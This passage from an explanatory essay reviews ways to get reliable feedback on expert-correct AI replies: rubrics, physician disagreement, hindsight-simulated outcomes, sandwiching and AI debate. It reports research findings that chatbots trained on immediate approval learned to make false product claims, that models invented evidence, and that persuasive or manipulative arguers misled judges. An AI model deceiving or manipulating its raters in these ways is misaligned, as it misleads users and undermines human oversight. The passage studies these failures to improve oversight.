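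Later research builds on the idea. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) applies it to rankings by a mixture of experts, non-experts and people in between. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* uses people's predictions about one another to decide whose forecasts to trust when nobody has a track record. The rule would be easy to try in RLHF because it would add only one question per comparison, but none of these studies tested it on ratings of AI replies.

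### Scoring against written criteria

A developer can ask experts to write down what a good reply contains instead of asking them to rate every reply. A written list of criteria for scoring outputs is called a **rubric**. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, and 262 physicians helped build it. AI systems wrote some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make models fail.

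Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each HealthBench conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a judge, normally an AI model, decides only whether the reply meets it. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, note that the AI judge agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

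Here is how an invented rubric for the fifth door-handle question would score three replies. The "mixed" reply offers the same help as the supportive one but also says the handle was safe.

| Criterion | Points | Supportive | Reassuring | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges how frightening the doubt is | +4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Offers help getting through the next 15 minutes without washing or checking | +8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
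| Says again that the handle was safe | −8 | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Score out of 12 | | 12 | −4 | 4 |

The judge can apply this rubric without understanding OCD, because it only has to check whether the reply says certain things. Most lay raters could do this too. The expert's knowledge goes into the criteria, which developers can then use on any number of replies.

The mixed reply shows a weakness of adding up points, because it does the one thing it shouldn't and still gets a third of the marks. With a longer rubric, a reply could collect enough points for tone and completeness to hide a dangerous mistake. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, is designed to avoid this by requiring a reply to meet enough of the criteria together, so that points on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another.

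Adding up points can also reward length, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. *HealthBench Professional*, a successor built around questions that clinicians ask ChatGPT at work, has at least three physicians write and revise each rubric. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that it has 525 cases and adjusts its scores for length. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes two industry benchmarks that subtract points for unsupported additions, and these penalties account for most of the gap between the leading models. Such a penalty would also discourage the long defence of the supportive reply that training on lay ratings could encourage.

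Developers test models with rubrics and, as *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) notes, also train them on rubric scores. A model can therefore learn the wrong behaviour from a mistaken criterion, just as it can from a mistaken rating.

Results also depend on which expert writes the rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), different clinicians wrote rubrics for the same cases, and each rubric was used to rank the same ten AI outputs. The median correlation between two clinicians' rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. Ignoring ties, this means two rubrics put a given pair of outputs in the same order about 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the later experiments, rankings from rubrics written by an AI model agreed with the clinicians' rankings about as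 well as the clinicians' rankings agreed with each other.

Experts may also be unable to write down everything they know. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, adapted a small language model to imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. When they gave the model an expert's stated criteria as well as the expert's background, its scores matched that expert's less often for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points, and more often for only one. Business ideas are more subjective than most medicine, and the experts wrote their criteria some time after scoring, so the criteria may have been partly an afterthought. Still, a good OCD therapist could easily leave something important out of a rubric.

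### Can a rubric handle "it depends"?

A rubric for a single conversation can take the circumstances into account. Physicians can write criteria that subtract points for reassurance when someone asks about a door handle for the fifth time, and that require urgent medical advice when someone has stepped on a needle.

A general rubric has to state the condition in the criterion itself. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that does this for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Failing to ask directly about suicidal thoughts when the user may be at risk counts as potentially very harmful. A chatbot also loses marks, though fewer, if it keeps asking when nothing suggests a greater risk. If the user shows no sign of risk and the chatbot raises no false alarm, the criteria don't apply. A chatbot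 therefore can't do well by learning to always ask.

Good criteria are harder to write when the deciding fact isn't in the conversation. Suppose a trainee paramedic asks how to treat a stab wound and doesn't mention whether the patient also hit his head. The criterion "advises against large volumes of fluid" would reward advice that could be dangerous if he did. A better criterion would credit a reply for asking about a head injury or saying that the advice changes if there is one.

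*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses an AI model to write rubrics. If a claim is debatable, the model must write a criterion that checks the reasoning instead of the conclusion. For decisions that affect safety, at least one criterion must check that the reply doesn't recommend something dangerous. These rules are sensible, but a model graded this way could learn to produce reasoning that satisfies a checklist and still reach a bad conclusion.

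Rubrics can give credit for actions that are right only under certain conditions, but whoever writes them has to think of those conditions. Someone who knows that low blood pressure can be right for a bleeding patient, but doesn't know that a brain injury reverses the advice, would write a rubric that is wrong in the most dangerous cases.

### How often physicians disagree

Experts often disagree, but all of these methods assume that they largely agree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether a reply met one HealthBench criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met overall. Two people answering "met" at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a huge margin.

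Missing information seems to be one cause of disagreement among physicians. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the medicine was uncertain but the conversation was clear. Perhaps physicians fill in missing details differently, and so judge the same reply with different patients in mind. They disagreed most, at 30.0%, on criteria about seeking more context, which are the ones that conditional actions depend on.

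But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how strict the physicians were also mattered little, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the overall disagreement rate. Physicians didn't agree more when judging cases in their own specialty, but this is weak evidence against sending questions to specialists, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician was given.

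Physicians disagree when diagnosing patients as well as when rating chatbots. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies were 75% concordant overall but only 48% concordant for borderline cases. In another study, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice agreed with their own earlier reading 53% of the time. Some disagreement between experts therefore comes from each expert's own inconsistency, and averaging more ratings should reduce its effect.

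### Psychiatrists with different outlooks

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection to relying on experts, arguing that much of their disagreement isn't inconsistency. After a 90-minute session of practising together and discussing their differences, three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and the severity of possible harm.

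Three psychiatrists rated the replies, and the reliability of their individual ratings ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Reliability here is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three ratings raised reliability to between 0.223 and 0.556.

Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most divisive. The typical rating differed from the group's average by 0.60 points for suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations were as divisive as those about suicide.

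Interviews showed that the three psychiatrists had different outlooks. One mainly considered whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest ratings. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make people close the chat and not try again. The third gave the lowest ratings, stressed cultural context, and wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 for how well they explained the AI's limits. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 on that scale, the third almost always gave a 2.

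More ratings from the same people wouldn't remove such differences, and an average would represent none of their views. One psychiatrist said that there is no objective test for a good response.

The study probably makes expert disagreement look worse than it is. It had only three raters, all trained in the United States. If most of the replies were fairly good, they differed little in quality, which lowers this kind of reliability score even when raters nearly agree. Having one strict rater and one lenient one also lowers it, although both might prefer the same reply in a side-by-side comparison, which RLHF usually uses.

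Some of the evidence for consistent outlooks is also unclear. The paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale, but in another that higher scores on the harm scales mean more harm. The strictest psychiatrist's harm ratings averaged more than 4.7, which could mean that this psychiatrist found the replies extremely harmful, as the paper concludes, or almost harmless.

Side-by-side comparisons don't solve the problem, though. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared replies from two versions of a therapy chatbot. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.184 on which reply was safer and 0.048 on which was better overall. These figures are low partly because the clinicians mostly preferred the same version, which makes agreement by chance more likely. Excluding ties, an individual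 clinician matched the majority of the others 80% of the time on safety and 65.5% on overall preference.

There is some reason for optimism about the door-handle question. Replies that risked reinforcing obsessive behaviour were among the less divisive in Jafari's study, at 0.48 points. Psychiatrists who disagree about how warm or complete a reply is may still agree that the chatbot shouldn't reassure someone for the fifth time.

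### Asking narrower questions

Experts seem to agree much better when the questions are more specific. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes an early trial in which 15 clinicians rated chatbot conversations about suicide risk using broad labels such as "neutral" and "missed opportunity". Their ratings were inconsistent.

Bentley and colleagues then tested a revised version. Six clinicians, three per conversation, rated 90 simulated conversations using a rubric with 30 specific items. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa, and all three gave the same verdict about 75% of the time. So clinicians can often agree when judging conversations about suicide. AI judges using the same rubric agreed with the clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, and *VERA-MH* (2026) partly attributes this to narrower questions and a fixed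 order for answering them.

But along with the narrower questions, the clinicians had training beforehand and feedback between batches, and all six worked for Spring Health, which developed the test. They may have learned to apply the company's standard consistently, but consistency doesn't show that the standard is right. Jafari and colleagues give a similar warning about extending their own practice session, since experts who discuss cases for long enough may simply start to conform.

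Narrower questions also leave the hardest decision to whoever writes them. Almost anyone could agree on whether a reply told the user again that the handle was safe, but the rubric's author must decide whether that should gain or lose points. Experts can also agree on the wrong criteria. A rubric that every trauma specialist agreed on in 1985 would have rewarded giving too much fluid.

### Keeping disagreements, or settling them with evidence

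If experts disagree because their outlooks differ, a developer can record the disagreement instead of averaging the ratings. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before rating, and that developers keep each outlook's ratings separate. A crisis line could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits its callers. When experts disagree strongly, the system could also act more cautiously or ask a human to review the reply.

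This is more honest than an average, but a chatbot still has to say something, and a general-purpose one often doesn't know whether the user is in crisis. More caution isn't always safer, because overly careful health answers can frighten people with OCD. Some disagreements are also about facts rather than outlook. If one expert thinks repeated reassurance helps people with OCD over the following months and another thinks it doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, and developers shouldn't treat both answers as equally valid.

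Outcome evidence can settle some of these factual disputes. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's criteria have no formal link to medical evidence, so it is unclear whether good evidence supports a high-scoring answer. Its own method generates criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, using a standard system for grading the strength of evidence. A rubric built this way from the European bleeding guideline could include the guideline's exception for brain injury and give less weight to recommendations based on weak trials.

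Guidelines can be out of date, and they don't cover everything. Nobody has tested what happens when a chatbot declines to answer the same question for the fifth time, so whoever writes a criterion for that case has to extrapolate from what happens between people, and two good clinicians might extrapolate differently.

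## Can raters judge results instead of first impressions?

The supportive reply to the fifth door-handle question looks worst right after it is given. A rater might like it more after learning that, three months later, the person asks such questions once a week instead of five times a day. A developer could collect the rating once the results are in, or have an AI model predict the results and show the rater the prediction straight away.

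### Showing the rater a simulated outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They argue that people who rate a conversation as soon as it ends are partly predicting how things will turn out, and that the AI system can influence that prediction. Ordinary RLHF can therefore reward a system for raising false hopes.

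Their main test used a shopping chatbot. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and has three to choose from. The chatbot has a table of their features, which the customer can't see. The researchers produced training data as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer buys one of the options in each shop, or nothing.
3. The customer learns whether each purchase meets the requirement.
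4. The customer says which shop gave better service.

The baseline, which stands in for ordinary RLHF, skips step 3. A single language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer, generated the outcomes and produced the ratings, so no human ratings were used in training. Each setting had 10,000 training comparisons.

The researchers scored how well customers really did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. For any other purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

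A chatbot trained on immediate verdicts got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true score was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on verdicts made with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the true score to 0.18. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and courses showed the same pattern.

The researchers then had 200 people use one of two trained chatbots. Participants decided what to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

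| | Trained on immediate verdicts | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to choose the more honest chatbot. But nobody spent real money, and the "outcome" was a fact already in the chatbot's table. Looking up a television's resolution is much easier than predicting how someone with OCD will be doing in three months. The experiment is also about false approval, where customers liked untrue claims. It didn't test whether people who dislike a correct action at first rate it higher in hindsight.

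### Users who don't notice the harm

Real users also rate conversations differently after seeing the results, but only if they notice that something went wrong. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the chatbot Claude. Conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted on Claude's words in a way that didn't fit their values, such as by sending a message it had drafted. This is partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. But when users had adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average.

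Someone with OCD could spend months getting reassurance and still give every reply a thumbs-up because each one brought relief. A developer would learn more from the person's score on a standard symptom scale than from asking whether they are satisfied.

### Good decisions that end badly

A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, so luck plays little part in whether the chatbot's advice was good. Luck matters more in medicine, where a patient's recovery or death doesn't reliably show whether a decision was sound. **Outcome bias** is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person judging it knows everything the decision maker knew.

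Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if the 70 applies only to patients who survive the operation, he could expect 13.8 more years with it (0.92 × 15) and 10 without it.

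Students gave the doctor's decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and gave the same decision −0.05 when the man died. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the experiment may understate the bias. In the same series of experiments, participants who were asked said outcomes shouldn't affect their ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

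Baron and Hershey think outcomes can be useful evidence. A single death is almost no evidence of whether a decision was good if its risks were already known, but a series of similar cases can show that the risks were different from what people thought.

### Why one patient from each group isn't enough

Suppose a treatment raises survival from 62% to 70%, as delaying fluid seemed to do in the 1994 trial. A rater compares one patient who got the better treatment with one who got the worse, and prefers the treatment whose patient lived.

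Both patients survive in 43% of such pairs and both die in 11%, so in more than half the pairs a rater judging by survival has no basis for choosing between the treatments. Only the patient given the better treatment survives in 0.70 × 0.38 = 26.6% of pairs, and only the other patient survives in 0.62 × 0.30 = 18.6%. When just one patient survives, the rater would therefore pick the worse treatment 41% of the time.

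Comparing groups helps, but the groups have to be large:

| Patients in each group | Better treatment has more survivors | Tie | Better treatment has fewer survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 19% |
| 10 | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| 100 | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| 300 | 98% | under 1% | 2% |

With 10 patients in each group, the better treatment does worse *more* often than with one patient in each group, because ties become rarer. A wrong verdict becomes unlikely only with about 300 patients in each group.

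A reward model could do this averaging itself. Luck is a random error, so it cancels out over enough single pairs. Leaving out ties, the fitted scores would end up about 0.36 apart in favour of the better treatment. But that requires hundreds of comparable cases, and few chatbot conversations are that alike. A developer who is already using a simulator would do better to show the rater 100 predicted patients for each option instead of one.

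### The result of the other choice

In one of Liang and colleagues' failed cases, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, so a rater judging the result would have had no reason to complain.

The researchers also tested a version of RLHS that reveals full information about every option, which would expose the cheaper dishwasher. That is possible in a shop, but a doctor can't treat the same man both with and without fluid. Seeing the other result can also bias raters. When Baron and Hershey described money gambles, participants judged a choice more favorably if the rejected option had turned out badly.

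Forecasting avoids this problem because a forecast usually doesn't change the event. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about news events that resolved days or weeks after the forecast date. They gave the model only news from before that date and rewarded it for assigning high probabilities to what then happened. On 293 separate questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its average squared error fell by 27%. The events were already over, so the researchers didn't have to wait for the outcomes. *ReLiveGym* (2026) similarly replays weeks of real events, and one method it tests adds the agents' past commitments and the settled outcomes to their memory each day.

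Medical records show only what happened under the treatment a patient got. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate doctors generates eight proposals for doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A second model, trained on how patients' stays ended, picks one.

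For 500 patients whose records weren't used in training, the estimated result was 0.21 better than the doctors' on the study's outcome scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.30). At an independent site, the estimated gain was 0.06, and the confidence interval included zero.

The intervals understate the uncertainty in these estimates. The estimates depend most on patients whose doctors chose what the system would have chosen. If doctors did that half the time, only 1 patient in 64 would match on all six decisions, or about eight of the 500. Doctors also treat sicker patients differently, sometimes for reasons nobody recorded. Pei and colleagues say the system would need testing on new patients before any clinical use.

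The most reliable way to learn how the other choice would have turned out is to assign the choices at random. For the door-handle question, that would mean a clinical trial in which consenting people with OCD get one kind of reply or the other for several months.

### Waiting long enough

Liang and colleagues prove that raters who see the results over a long enough period give nearly the same ratings as they would if they knew the whole future, provided that later results count for less than earlier ones. The length of time needed depends on how quickly the weight of later results declines. If each day counts 1% less than the day before, a rater who sees only the first month could miss up to 73% of the total value at stake. With a full year of results, that falls to about 2.5%.

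Raters can also reach the wrong answer if they judge results too soon. A day after asking about the door handle for the fifth time, a person who got reassurance may still feel better than one who didn't. At the US Air Force Academy, even end-of-course exam results favoured professors whose students did worse later.

Long follow-up has practical problems too. Some people stop responding, and they may be the ones who got worse. The developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Many other things affect a person over three months, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from a single reply. Comparing chatbots that behave differently throughout the follow-up period would probably work better than rating individual replies.

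### When the simulator makes the same mistake

Simulating results avoids the wait for real ones, but the predictions have to be right. Liang and colleagues found that a much weaker simulator still helped, raising the true score from −0.71 to 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the stronger simulator. They also note that if the simulator doesn't see the chatbot's conversation, the chatbot can't gain anything by exaggerating how good the outcome will be.

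That protects against deception but not against a mistaken simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that someone with OCD will be calmer in three months if the chatbot keeps reassuring them, the rater will see a calm patient and choose the reassuring reply, perhaps with more confidence than before. This would be a systematic error, so simulating more patients wouldn't remove it. Language models can describe the standard treatments for anxiety, so they may predict outcomes better than lay raters, but a developer should check their predictions against real patients first.

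Simulated people also tend to be too easy to please. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, showed less frustration and rated the service more highly. A simulated patient might accept the supportive reply and get through the next 15 minutes without washing, when a real one would close the chat.

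Using real data to build the simulator seems to help. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 283 people compared assistants. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user beat the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, while one trained with a simulator fitted to real users' messages beat it 58% of the time. But this measured how well the simulator imitates a user during a chat, not how well it predicts the user's health afterwards.

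A simulator that starts out accurate may not stay accurate. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports that a fixed model for predicting results gave useful feedback early in training but became less reliable as the system it was training changed.

How developers train the simulator matters too. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a language model that accurately predicted what would happen when a simulated robot pushed a cube. They trained it further on truthful verdicts about which of two descriptions was closer to what had happened. The model then put 33 to 43% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred in the situation it was predicting, and it rejected some safe pushes.

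For example, suppose the cube ends up on the left or the right equally often and never in the middle. "Middle" is closer to the truth than "left" whenever the cube goes right, and closer than "right" whenever it goes left, so it wins half of its comparisons, just as "left" and "right" do. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives each of the three a probability of one third, when "middle" should get zero. Training on the outcomes themselves didn't have this problem.

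### Where outcome ratings would help

Outcome ratings work best when results come quickly, are easy to measure, and cover many similar cases. Stall recovery is a good example, because a flight simulator that models stalls accurately can show the results of both responses within a minute. AI tutoring is another, if the developer tests students in their next course and not just at the end of the session.

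Asking patients with colds to rate their doctors two weeks later would probably remove some of the one-star ratings for doctors who don't prescribe antibiotics, since most patients will have recovered by then. It wouldn't reveal the rare extra case of pneumonia, which can only be detected by comparing thousands of patients. Results are even harder to judge for OCD, but a trial could measure symptoms over several months. Raters judging the treatment of a bleeding patient should see survival figures from trials rather than one patient's outcome.

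Outcome ratings are much less useful for rare emergencies such as the fire at Mann Gulch, because there are too few similar cases to separate skill from luck. They also can't settle disagreements about values, such as whether a triage plan is fair.

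## Can explanation or debate help a non-expert recognise a correct action?

A rater who marks down the supportive reply may simply not know how OCD works, which someone could explain to them. People found exposure therapy more credible after reading a short rationale for it. An AI system could attach a similar rationale to its own reply, or a second system could argue against the reply while the first defends it. Either way, the rater relies on an AI system for knowledge they lack and has to decide how far to trust it.

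### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed testing such help with an experiment called **sandwiching**. Researchers choose a task on which an AI system is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another. For replies to people with OCD, it could work like this:

1. Lay raters, helped by an AI system, try to pick out the good replies or train a chatbot to give them. They may not ask a clinician or read anything clinicians have written on the subject.
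2. Once the raters are confident in the result, OCD specialists check it.
3. Researchers look at where the raters went wrong, change the kind of help, and start again.

The experiment excludes expert help, even though specialists are available, because it is practice for a time when AI systems know more than any specialist.

One reader of Cotra's proposal doubted it would work, and compared it to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs, and the lawyer knows the law. People have worked this way for centuries, but the reader would still expect a better contract from an owner who also knew the law.

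Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered exam questions from many subjects, and questions about a story they had too little time to read. They could consult a chatbot that often made mistakes. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one person in each group who did far better unaided than the rest.

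A follow-up, *Confirmation bias* (2025), tested several ways of assisting human judges in two studies and found no overall advantage for any of them, partly because the model the judges consulted was already very accurate and therefore hard to improve on. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same design to people who ask an AI system to write software but can't check the code.

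Average accuracy can hide the case that matters most for expert-correct actions, in which the rater starts with a wrong answer. A rater who thinks a supportive reply is cruel has to be persuaded to change their mind, whereas any decent hint will help someone who knows nothing about an exam question and is only guessing.

### One adviser or two debaters

In **debate**, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers usually compare debate with **consultancy**, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

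In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and advice from a single AI on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either two debaters or one adviser, all played by GPT-4o, and then judged the claim again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

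With debate, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. But the consultancy average combines four very different situations:

| | Judges who began right: still right afterwards | Judges who began wrong: right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the correct answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

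A lone correct adviser persuaded three quarters of the judges who started with the wrong answer, which is what a developer would want for the supportive reply, but a lone incorrect adviser also persuaded about half of those who started with the right one.

### What this means for a system that explains itself

A system that defends its own reply is a lone adviser, so these figures give a rough idea of what its explanations would do to a rater's mistakes. Combining the four groups in the table gives:

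| | Before the adviser spoke | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who rejected the adviser's answer when it was correct (false rejection) | 38% | 16% |
| Judges who accepted the adviser's answer when it was wrong (false approval) | 39% | 63% |

The adviser's arguments raised judges' acceptance of correct and wrong answers by about the same amount, 22 and 23 points respectively.

That can still be worthwhile if the system is usually right. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 replies are correct. At these rates, adding an explanation would cut false rejections from about 343 to 145 and raise false approvals from 39 to 63. Total mistakes would fall by almost half, but raters would now approve most of the bad replies they are meant to catch.

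By the same arithmetic, a lone adviser would beat debate's 70.1% accuracy if it were right more than about 70% of the time. This assumes that the adviser's own mistakes would be no more convincing than the wrong answers Rahman and colleagues assigned to GPT-4o. They may well be more convincing, since the adviser would be giving its best answer. Training would make them more convincing still if developers rewarded explanations that raters accept, because the adviser would learn to persuade. Training on approval has already taught question-answering models to invent evidence.

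Explanations therefore seem safest when they don't depend on the system being rated. A developer could write one briefing on reassurance and OCD, have specialists check it, and show it to raters before they see any replies. The briefing would cover when reassurance is fine as well as when it does harm.

### When the judge starts out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied mistaken judges more deliberately in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people don't know about, such as controlled nuclear fusion in laboratories, and arranged for about half their judges to hold a false belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to get a question about 1970s aviation policy wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters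 and the adviser, and each person took part only once.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a lone adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. There were only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is only 7.6 percentage points above what random guessing would be expected to achieve.

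Both studies include enough detail to work out what happened to the judges who started out wrong and to those who started out right, though in Rahman and colleagues' study this is possible only for the people with mainstream views.

| Study | Method | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 42% | 36% |
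| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected mistaken judges about as often as consultancy did, even though half the advisers in consultancy were arguing for the wrong answer. Its advantage came almost entirely from keeping judges who were already right from being misled. That is valuable, but a rater who dislikes the supportive reply starts out wrong and needs to be corrected. In both studies, most judges who began wrong were still wrong after a debate.

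Strongly held mistakes are even harder to correct. In Rahman's study, debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers judges had held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with high confidence. The study was not a severe test of deep conviction, because the sceptics' first answers were almost as accurate as the mainstream group's (62% and 64%).

Voting after a debate helps some groups and not others. When Carro and colleagues put their judges into groups of three, the majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% afterwards. In groups where most members held the false belief, the majority was right only 19% of the time before and 42% afterwards. Too many of these voters were still wrong after the debate for a majority vote to help, as with the lay raters who share a mistake about OCD. Letting people discuss the question after the debate had no measurable further benefit.

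After a debate, judges who were very sure of their answer (at least 85 out of 100) were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A developer could keep those verdicts and send the rest to a specialist, although the rest would be nearly three quarters of them. Doing the same after consultancy, where the judge hears from a lone adviser, would be dangerous because the judges' confidence was less accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying "50%" every time.

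### When the judge is another AI

Developers often use AI judges instead of people, and Carro's results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut the small model Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. It also seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85% to 79%, though that could be chance.

The researchers also told some AI judges to hold the false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in that role fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose, but only from 4% to 20%. These judges may just have been playing their assigned part, because the researchers told them to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to change their minds if they heard good reasons.

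Rahman and colleagues got a more positive result. Their AI judges, which imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 70.1% for humans. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how firmly the assigned beliefs overrode the models' prior knowledge. Until someone explains the difference, developers shouldn't assume that debate will correct an AI judge that has learned a lay misconception from its training data.

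### Style can win debates

Debate also exposes judges to more rhetoric. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and choose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used one of four devices: unnecessary length, jargon, fallacies, or repeatedly returning to an early impression. The researchers assigned the device to the side accusing the culprit in some of these debates and to the other side in the rest, keeping the facts of the story the same.

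On average, the devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), about as much as the gain from debate in Rahman's study. All four shifted verdicts in the same direction, but none had a clear effect by itself. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding and jargon may have less effect. But a system trained to win would go through the same kind of selection.

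Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a device. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of those who could not. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who wrote about things like motive. Asking raters to list the evidence before they decide might help, although people who look for evidence may just be better judges.

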